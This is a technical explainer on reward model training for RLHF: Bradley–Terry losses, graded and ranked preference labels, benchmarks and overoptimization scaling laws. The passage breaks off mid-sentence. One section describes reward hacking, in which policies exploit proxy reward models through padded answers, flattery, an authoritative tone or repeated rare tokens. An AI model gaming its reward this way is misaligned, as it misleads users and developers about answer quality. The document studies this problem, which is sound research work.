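# Graded, Ranked and Binary Preferences in Reward Model Training

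## How reward models learn from comparisons and how policies exploit them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score, which should track how good the response is. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model until its responses earn higher scores. RLHF exists because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Reward models are therefore usually trained on pairs of responses with the better one marked. Each mark carries very little information, and a language model in training often finds responses that score well without being good. Researchers have tried richer data, including labels for how much better one response is, fixed quality grades, rankings of several responses, and deliberately bad responses.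 Whether any of this makes a reward model harder to exploit is disputed, and the answer depends on details of the standard method.

### From prompts to a trained policy

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the training of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, as the standard recipe. The developers first fine-tuned a language model on roughly 10,000 example answers so that it would follow instructions. They then sampled several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, had people compare the responses, and trained a reward model on the comparisons. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model in this stage the policy.

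The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number.

Policy training normally includes a brake. Without one, the algorithm would follow the score anywhere, including into text that the starting model would never have written. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

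Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, $y$ a response that the policy $\pi$ writes, $r(x,y)$ its score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy often writes responses that the starting model would rarely write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

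The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies each response's original probability by an exponential of its score, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta=1$, a bad response whose score is three points too high becomes about twenty times as likely, relative to other responses, as it would be with the correct score.

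### The Bradley–Terry loss

To get scores out of comparisons, developers need an assumption about how quality produces choices. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Every item has a strength $p>0$, and a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, so an item twice as strong as its rival wins two times in three. A neural network can output negative numbers, so the strength becomes the exponential of the score, $p=e^{r}$. Write $r_w$ for the score of the response that won the comparison and $r_l$ for the score of the one that lost. Dividing numerator and denominator by $e^{r_w}$ gives

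$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}=\sigma(r_w-r_l),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Training looks for the network weights that make the recorded labels most probable. If the labels are independent of one another given the scores, the probability of the whole dataset is a product of such terms. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into something to minimise. The loss for one pair is

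$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the better response a 2 and the worse one a 1. The gap is 1, so the model assigns the recorded label a probability of $\sigma(1)=0.731$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.731=0.313$. If the annotator had marked the other response, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.313. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693 whichever response the annotator marked.

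The gradient shows what training does with the pair. For network weights $\theta$ it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\big(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta r_w-\nabla_\theta r_l\big).$$

A training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the model still assigns to the wrong order, which is 0.269 in the example and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Because the gradient never reaches zero, the gap for a pair whose label never varies keeps widening, more and more slowly, for as long as training lasts, whether the real difference in quality is large or trivial.

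These formulas depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at $12-11=1$, so the probability, loss and gradient stay the same. In general $(r_w+c)-(r_l+c)=r_w-r_l$, and the constant $c$ can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare responses only within a prompt. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) states the same fact in terms of strengths, which the data determine only up to a common positive factor (multiplying strengths by $e^{c}$ adds $c$ to the scores). It also holds for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The constant doesn't affect policy training either, because $e^{c/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$ in the formula for the best policy, and cancels.

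So a score of 2 has no absolute meaning. It only ranks a response above one that scored 1 on the same prompt, and both may be poor. The comparison data have the same limitation because, as Lambert points out, an annotator can pick a winner even when every response to the prompt is wrong.

### Reward hacking and the gold-reward experiment

Any reward model trained on a finite sample misjudges some responses. Policy training makes those errors matter because it searches for high-scoring responses, which include the ones the reward model overrates. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score by exploiting these errors while true quality stagnates or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shift of probability towards responses that maximise the proxy (the trained reward model, which stands in for the real objective) and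 degrade what developers actually want. The survey lists padded answers, flattery and an authoritative tone as examples. Lambert adds an odder case, in which policies repeat rare tokens because some quirk of the reward model's training raises the score of those tokens. Such features are shortcuts, meaning that they accompany a high score without making a response good.

Reward hacking differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of its task. A policy that hacks its reward has become better at getting high scores from its reward model, which is what it was trained to do, and the improvement carries over to new prompts.

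If researchers used human judges to track how a policy exploits a reward model, they would have to buy new judgements at every stage of every training run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the scores of a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth. Their design became the template for later tests. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score of the resulting responses, which costs almost nothing.

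They optimised in two ways. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly with the KL penalty set to zero. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which changes no weights: the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite. Both gave the same picture. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and turned down. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

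$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta' d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta'\log d),$$

with separately fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ for each method ($\beta'$ has nothing to do with the penalty $\beta$ above). Setting the derivative of the first formula to zero puts its peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta'$, with height $\alpha^2/4\beta'$. Halving $\beta'$ would thus double the true quality on offer at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula on data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it up to $n=60{,}000$.

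Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta'$. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons; below that, the proxies hardly beat chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and, surprisingly, did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Lambert, however, credits the penalty with reducing over-optimisation at the same distance. The 2022 result may well depend on training settings, a caveat the paper includes.

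Why does the gold score fall at all, when it could simply level off? Imagine that the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gold score then rises in a straight line with the proxy score, with slope

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})},$$

which is always positive. Noise of this kind makes the policy disappointing but never makes it worse. Gao and colleagues put the downturn mainly down to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a proxy may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. This bears directly on the choice of data. Cleaner labels on the same responses would mostly reduce the noise, whereas the downturn calls for a reward model that ranks unfamiliar responses correctly, a property known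 as robustness.

This set-up is limited because the gold reward model is itself a model from the same family as the proxies, and the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

A follow-up, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), measures how much a reward model can improve with more binary comparisons. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The study optimised by best-of-$n$ and by reweighting sampled responses, without training a policy. The peak gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

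Their theory sets a ceiling on the possible gain in gold score:

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{B,\;\log(1+2qM)\}}$$

Here $s$ is the spread of gold scores, $B$ the permitted KL divergence, and $q$ the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The proof of the data term depends only on the responses that appear in the comparisons, so it would still hold if each label revealed the exact gold scores. In this model, richer labels on the same responses therefore cannot raise the ceiling, and enough well-chosen binary comparisons already come within a factor of about 1.4 of it. But the model assumes that the quality of one response carries no information about any other. Real reward models generalise from features that responses share, so any benefit from richer data would have to come from improving that generalisation.

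### What a label can record

Take the prompt "Why does the Moon have phases?" and three responses sampled from a language model.

- A: "The Sun lights half of the Moon at all times. As the Moon orbits the Earth, we see a changing share of the lit half."
- B: "It depends on where the Moon is in relation to the Earth and the Sun."
- C: "The Earth's shadow falls on part of the Moon."

A is correct and complete, B is correct but lacks detail, and C is wrong because it describes a lunar eclipse. A developer creates a fourth response, D, by prompting a language model to insert one error into A. The model replaces "orbits the Earth" with "spins on its axis".

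| Format | What the dataset holds |
|---|---|
| Binary pair | A is better than C |
| Graded preference | A is significantly better than C; A is slightly better than B |
| Quality level | A is good, B is normal, C is bad |
| Ranking | A, then B, then C |
| Synthetic negative | A is better than D, with no human judgement of D |

A binary pair records only which response was preferred. "A over B" and "A over C" therefore enter the Bradley–Terry loss in the same form, even though the gap between A and C is far larger than the gap between A and B.

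Graded preferences also record how much better one response is than the other. Lambert gives a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and mentions early work on chat models in which developers collected labels on an eight-point scale, then reduced them to binary labels before training.

A quality level rates a single response on its own. If annotators apply the scale consistently, "bad" means the same for C as for an answer about tax law, so quality levels can provide a fixed point across prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss lacks. A response whose level is fixed in advance can serve as an anchor for placing other scores. However, quality levels don't rank two responses at the same level.

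Ranking yields more comparisons for each response an annotator reads. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so three responses give 3 pairs and nine give 36. But a ranking that places B between A and C doesn't show which of the two B is closer to.

Synthetic negatives add responses that ordinary sampling may never produce, such as D, which shares nearly all its words with A and so isolates a single error. Lambert describes a variant for instructions that a program can check. The developer asks a model for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", asks again without that condition, and pairs the two poems under the full prompt. No annotator has to read either poem, so the label is right only if the procedure worked. Any trace that the procedure leaves in its output also predicts the label just as well as the error does.

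### Benchmarks built on fixed responses

A benchmark, a fixed set of responses whose correct order is known, takes fewer resources to run than a gold-reward experiment. *RewardBench* (2024), the first such benchmark, covers chat, reasoning and safety. It gives each prompt one chosen and one rejected response and measures how often a reward model scores the chosen one higher, so guessing yields 50 percent.

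*RM-Bench* tests whether a reward model's scores reflect small differences in content rather than differences in style. Each prompt has three chosen and three rejected responses, with one of each in a concise, a detailed and a heavily formatted style. *AdaJudge* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes nine comparisons per prompt, the hardest of which pair a plainly written chosen response with a more elaborate rejected one. When *RM-Bench* (2024) appeared, even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat random guessing when style favored the rejected response.

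*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first version, and leading models score at least 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, usually with one correct response among four, so guessing yields 25 percent. One domain, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a wider margin than the differences among the right answers.

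In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered items from the first *RewardBench* in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, typing errors and added quotation marks, and measured the drop in accuracy. They also found a shortcut in the original test. Every chosen answer to a mathematics problem had its result in a typeset box, while every rejected answer had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from above 95 percent to 73 percent.

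None of the four scores involves training a policy. The reward model only ranks existing responses, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones, and training steers it towards those that the reward model overrates. Evidence is mixed on whether the scores predict the outcome of policy training. *RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation with policy performance. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark tracks best-of-$n$ results well, but that a high-scoring reward model can still give poor results in PPO if it descends from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher *RewardBench* scores tended to produce worse policies.

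## The case for plain binary pairs

Asking only which of two responses is better seems wasteful. Two scores can be sorted to produce a comparison, but they can't be recovered from it. More generally, the data processing inequality in information theory implies that processing a dataset can't add information about whatever one wants to estimate. An annotator who rates response A at 5 and response C at 2 therefore seems to have supplied more information than one who says only that A is better.

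But this assumes that people compare two items by privately scoring each one and then reporting the order. If they compare them in some other way, a direct comparison may be more accurate than one derived from their scores.

### Comparing and scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They gave each task to 100 workers, randomly assigning each worker a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets.

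| Task | Error, direct comparison | Error, converted scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
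| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and less error-prone in every task. The taglines and search results have no true answer, so "error" there means disagreement among workers. The tagline task is probably the closest of the seven to judging a chatbot's responses, and comparing had its smallest advantage there.

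Fewer errors per answer don't settle the matter, because each comparison yields at most one bit. Shah and colleagues therefore asked how noisy scores must be before comparisons give better estimates. In their model, $d$ items have unknown qualities and workers give $n$ answers, spread evenly. A score equals the item's quality plus normal noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. A comparison reports the sign of the difference between two qualities plus normal noise with variance $\sigma_o^2$. (This is the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry with normal noise in place of logistic noise.) For the best estimator in the worst case, the expected squared error per item is

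$$\text{scores: }\;\frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n},\qquad\text{comparisons: between }\;0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}\;\text{ and }\;\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n},$$

where $\kappa=\Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function, and no quality exceeds $B$ in size. Both errors contain the factor $d/n$, so the choice depends on the noise and not on the amount of data. Comparisons certainly win when $\sigma_o^2<\kappa^2\sigma_c^2/5$. Since $\kappa$ is at most 1/4, that requires scores with at least 80 times the noise variance of comparisons. Scores certainly win only when $\sigma_c^2<0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2$, which is even more extreme. The theorem gives no verdict on the wide range in between, where most real tasks presumably fall. The practical advice in the paper is to collect a few answers of each kind on items with known values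 and measure the noise.

The researchers also estimated the true values in three of the tasks from the answers of five workers of each kind. For the distances between cities, comparisons cut the squared error from 0.330 to 0.168. They did somewhat better on piano notes and no better on spelling (0.358 against 0.350 for scores). But comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks, including spelling, where the rank correlation with the truth was 0.277 against 0.129.

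These results are evidence against asking annotators to score single responses, but they are little evidence against graded preferences, since an annotator who marks A as "significantly better" than C is still comparing. It is also unclear whether the advantage of comparing carries over to chatbots. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examines two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses directly and marked the better one as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores served as the preference. Agreement was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only weak evidence that annotators agree more when they score responses than when they compare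 them, because the prompts, responses and annotators also differed.

### Inferring strength from disagreement

Even if annotators could report strength reliably, it might be redundant. Suppose that a share $p$ of annotators prefer A to B. At a score gap of $\Delta$, the average Bradley–Terry loss on the pair is

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(\Delta)-p$, so the loss is lowest at

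$$\Delta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 73% of annotators prefer A to B, the reward gap is 1; at 88% it is 2, and at 95% it is 3. So the reward model learns how much better A is, even though each annotator only said which response they preferred.

This works well when the same items are compared many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a public chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. But in reward-model training, a response typically appears in just one comparison, and a single label cannot show how often annotators would disagree. The standard error of a gap estimated from one pair is roughly $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $p$ is the probability that one response is preferred. Estimating a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.25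 would therefore take about 80 labels on that pair.

The reward model must therefore generalise across similar pairs. If thousands of pairs set a full answer against a vague one, and 73% of the labels favour the full answer, a network that represents these pairs alike will learn a reward gap of about 1 for all of them. Sun and colleagues prove that a small network recovers the true differences as comparisons accumulate, provided that its input features capture everything relevant and quality varies smoothly with them. But their bound on the error in a gap contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, which is about 5 for a pair with 73% agreement and 150 for one with 99.3%. Large gaps are the hardest to estimate, and annotators could mark them directly with a "significantly better" label.

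A deeper problem is that the gap between two scores depends on how much annotators disagree, as well as on how much better one response is. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula: each response has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between the biases on two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. The unit of the score is therefore the typical spread of annotators' biases. Suppose 99 annotators in 100 prefer response A from the Moon example to a copy with one misspelt word. The gap is 4.6. Suppose also that A beats the vague response B only 73% of the time, because some annotators like B for being short. That gap is 1, so the reward model will treat the typo as more than four times as important as the missing explanation. Because a small improvement that everyone notices can look like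 a large one, a developer who wants to distinguish the two has to ask annotators about size in some form, for instance how strong their preference is or how much they would pay for the better response.

Divided opinion causes the opposite problem. If half the annotators strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other, the formula gives a gap of zero, just as it does when nobody has a preference. Zhang and colleagues found opposed preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after excluding pairs on which annotators recorded only ties or slight preferences. Over 75% of the disagreements involved issues such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, so most reflected taste or interpretation rather than carelessness.

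They also tested whether reward models pick up this disagreement. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they trained separate Bradley–Terry reward models for the two datasets. On 500 held-out examples from each, they measured the probability that a pair on which annotators were divided would get a smaller score gap than a pair with high agreement. The reward models reached 0.44 to 0.49, no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote did not help, although preference strength is supposed to emerge from exactly that data. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority votes could partly detect indifference. It gave the chosen response an average winning probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed on a preference and 0.66 when most called it a tie.

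Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response, fitted to all the annotators' labels, including ties and the distinction between slight and significant preferences. This model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted preferences as accurately as Bradley–Terry. An older version that learned only from which response won scored 0.549 and 0.573, and it was much less accurate. The two versions also treat correlated judgements differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to the strength labels alone.

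### When only the order matters

Perhaps a reward model doesn't need to know sizes. In best-of-$n$ sampling it only has to pick the best response, and scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same pick as scores of 1, 2 and 10. Sun and colleagues call the required property order consistency. For any two responses with true qualities $r_1$ and $r_2$ and learned scores $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$,

$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)(r_1-r_2)>0.$$

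Any strictly increasing function of true quality satisfies this. Nobody observes true quality, so training can only aim for agreement with the annotators. Sun and colleagues prove that such agreement carries over to the true order, but their guarantee requires annotators to be right more than 90% of the time on nearly all pairs. This is a strong requirement, given how often annotators disagree.

If only the order of responses matters, Bradley–Terry is just one option. The paper's alternative ignores the pairing, labels every winner 1 and every loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score has a zero point, where a response is as likely to win as to lose against a typical opponent. Zero is still not an absolute standard, because the typical opponent may be poor.

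Sun and colleagues compared the methods in over 12,000 runs, using responses from six language models to prompts from two datasets. They used gold reward models in place of annotators and judged each method by the gold score of the response it picked from 500. With 40,000 labels, they varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% were wrong, but the classifiers' scores fell less as errors increased. This is somewhat surprising because the simulated errors followed the logistic pattern that Bradley–Terry assumes. The reward models were small networks or decision trees working on fixed features, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a fully trained language model.

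Order consistency does not require the two responses to answer the same prompt. Two responses that one model writes to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, which makes them hard to judge. Pairing responses to different prompts widens the average gap in quality, and Sun and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, this raises the share of correct labels. It also improved the reward models in their experiments. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar, middling quality, where same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model. The gain was smaller when the two responses were the best and worst of ten, but pairing across prompts did no evident harm.

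Comparing responses across prompts would also fix the constant that same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. But the annotator here was a gold model, which can compare any two responses because it scores each one. A person may not be able to say sensibly whether a poem is better than tax advice. Scores can also be misleading when compared across datasets. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, includes average scores from one Bradley–Terry reward model on several public datasets. Rejected responses in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.1, while chosen responses in HH-RLHF averaged −4.2. This doesn't show that the rejected responses were better, because Bradley–Terry scores have no shared zero across datasets.

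The argument from order also weakens once a developer trains a policy, because larger score gaps produce larger shifts in probability under the KL-penalised objective. Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes the overall scale but keeps the relative spacing. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, while scores of 0, 1 and 10 become −0.82, −0.59 and 1.41. The order is the same in both groups, but training discourages the middle response only in the second.

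There is some direct evidence that the size of score differences matters here. In one stage of *Rufus-Air*, which trained the model to search the web, a language model graded answers from 0 to 1. With the division step, a lone success in a group of 16 received the same boost whether it led by 1.0 or by 0.1. Dropping that step preserved the size of the lead and gave better results on held-out questions at every matched check. The policy evidently benefited from more than the order of the grades, though these grades did not come from a reward model trained on pairs.

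### Current practice

Plain Bradley–Terry training remains the default. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists it as the most common objective for reward models and attributes the popularity of pairwise data to simplicity. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also treats it as standard, then proposes a change. Lambert reports that developers who collect strength ratings usually reduce them to "chosen" and "rejected", and that no modified loss has become standard. Meta, for example, used a strength margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3.

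NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on 82,000 pairs, some of them synthetic. About 36,000 pairs came from HelpSteer3, where annotators had rated each preference from −3 to 3. The team used these ratings only to discard ties and identify the preferred response. Policy training against this reward model raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat, from 71.7 to 89.9, but lowered its score on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow exact instructions, from 66.3 to 45.5. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable, so the team used prompts similar to those. The paper's reward model ablations vary the base model and its size but not the labels, so they don't show what using the strength of each preference would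 have added.

*Rufus-Air* uses an existing 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model for its final stage, with similar precautions. The report warns that the scores are unbounded and noisy, and that a higher score does not always mean a better response. The developers put this stage last to limit the time the policy has to exploit the reward model, and they penalized long responses. The policy's win rate in creative writing rose from 38.6% to 53.0%. Prompts from HelpSteer3 worked less well. The reward model scored the responses inconsistently, and the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions.

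## The case for recording how strongly a response is preferred

Binary comparisons teach a reward model how often annotators prefer one response to another, which is a poor guide to how much better that response is. An annotator who has just read both responses can also judge how much better the preferred one is, and many datasets include such a label. But a label like "significantly better" is not a number, so a developer who wants to train on it must first decide how it should affect the gap between the two responses' reward scores.

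### Margins, weights and soft labels

The plain Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta=r_w-r_l$ is the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards. Developers have changed this loss in several ways, using numbers they set by hand.

In 2023, Meta's developers subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap when they trained a reward model for Llama 2:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

In one version, the margin $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, a gap of 4 gives the same loss as a gap of 1 with no margin.

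Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number to the front of the loss:

$$-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

A weight of 3 has the same effect as putting the pair into the dataset three times. It makes the pair count for more without requiring a gap of any particular size.

A soft label treats the strength as a probability $p$ that the winner really is better:

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

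Typical values of $p$ are 0.95 for the strongest label and 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for progressively weaker ones. The loss is lowest when the reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the same gap as when a share $p$ of annotators prefer the winner.

Suppose an annotator marks answer A from the Moon example as significantly better than the wrong answer C, and the current gap is 1. A negative gradient means the next training step widens the gap.

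| Loss | Gradient on the gap | Best gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | σ(1) − 1 = −0.269 | None; wider is always better |
| Margin of 3 | σ(1 − 3) − 1 = −0.881 | None |
| Scaled by 3 | 3 × (σ(1) − 1) = −0.807 | None |
| Soft label of 0.95 | σ(1) − 0.95 = −0.219 | 2.94 |

The margin and the weight give similar gradients here, but the gradients diverge as the gap grows. At a gap of 5, the margin gives a gradient of −0.119, while the scaled loss gives −0.020. The soft label gives a weaker gradient than the plain loss, even for the strongest label on the scale. It also sets the gap at which the gradient reaches zero, which is 2.94 for "significantly better" and 1.10 for "slightly better", if "slightly better" has a value of 0.75.

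### Learning the thresholds

These losses give no basis for scoring "significantly better" as 3 rather than 2 or 5. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-set numbers with ordinal regression, a long-established statistical method for ordered categories. It treats the gap as a position on a line and divides the line into intervals, one for each label. In this model, the annotator sees the gap with some random error and chooses the label for the interval in which it seems to fall.

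Let $s$ be the first response's score minus the second's, so that it can be negative. With labels running from −3 to 3, where 0 is a tie, six thresholds $\zeta_{-3}<\zeta_{-2}<\zeta_{-1}<\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3$ separate the seven intervals. The probability of a positive label $k$ is

$$P(k\mid s)=\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-s)-\sigma(\zeta_k-s),$$

with $\zeta_4=\infty$. A tie corresponds to the interval between $\zeta_{-1}$ and $\zeta_1$, and the negative labels work in the same way. The loss is $-\log P$, and training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model.

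Take made-up thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. At a gap of 1, the model gives "significantly better" a probability of 0.12, "better" 0.26, "slightly better" 0.24 and a tie 0.20, which leaves 0.18 for the labels that favour the second response. The gradient of the loss on the gap simplifies to

$$1-\sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-s)-\sigma(\zeta_k-s).$$

For "slightly better", the gradient is zero at a gap of 1, the midpoint between 0.5 and 1.5. At a gap of 4 it is +0.895, so training reduces the winning response's lead, which the plain loss never does. "Significantly better" has no upper threshold, so its loss reduces to $-\log\sigma(s-\zeta_3)$, which is Meta's margin loss with a learned margin. With $\zeta_3=3$, the gradient at a gap of 1 is again −0.881, and, as with the plain loss, no finite gap minimizes the loss.

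Afsharrad and colleagues also tried an "all-threshold" loss, which adds a logistic penalty for each of the six thresholds based on which side of it the gap falls. This loss penalizes a prediction that is off by three levels more heavily than a prediction that is off by one.

Learned thresholds can grow without limit unless they are penalized. If every training pair already falls in the right interval, doubling all the scores and thresholds keeps each pair in its interval but moves it further from the boundaries, which lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite solution is best. They add a penalty of $\lambda\sum_k\zeta_k^2$, which also restrains the scores because the gaps between them have to fit between the thresholds. In a run without the penalty, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. With $\lambda$ at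 0.1 or 1, they settled, and scores on held-out responses stayed roughly between −2 and 2.

The thresholds may also be symmetric. If the order of the responses doesn't affect annotators' judgments, swapping the two should only reverse the label, for example from "slightly better" to "slightly worse". Under the model, this means $\zeta_{-k}=-\zeta_k$, so three thresholds determine all six. But real annotators may favor one position. Those in *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, although stronger language models may have written more of the second responses.

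### Size or popularity

The losses differ most in cases that plain labels get wrong. In the earlier example, 99 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to a copy with one misspelt word, but only 73 prefer A to the vague answer B. Suppose the annotators also report how strong each preference is. All of them call the typo a slight difference, while 73 say A is significantly better than B and 27 say B is slightly better. Minimising each loss over these labels, with the numbers given above, produces the following gaps.

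| Loss | A over the misspelt copy | A over the vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Margin | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Scaled | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Soft label | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Ordinal regression | 1.0 | 3.6 |

Margins and weights reduce the distortion, but the typo still gets the larger penalty. Soft labels make the two penalties about equal. Only ordinal regression penalizes the missing explanation clearly more than the typo, because a "slightly better" label limits the reward gap no matter how many annotators agree on it.

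Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, defend graded labels on quite different grounds. They turn each label into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, train with the soft-label loss, and assume that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response:

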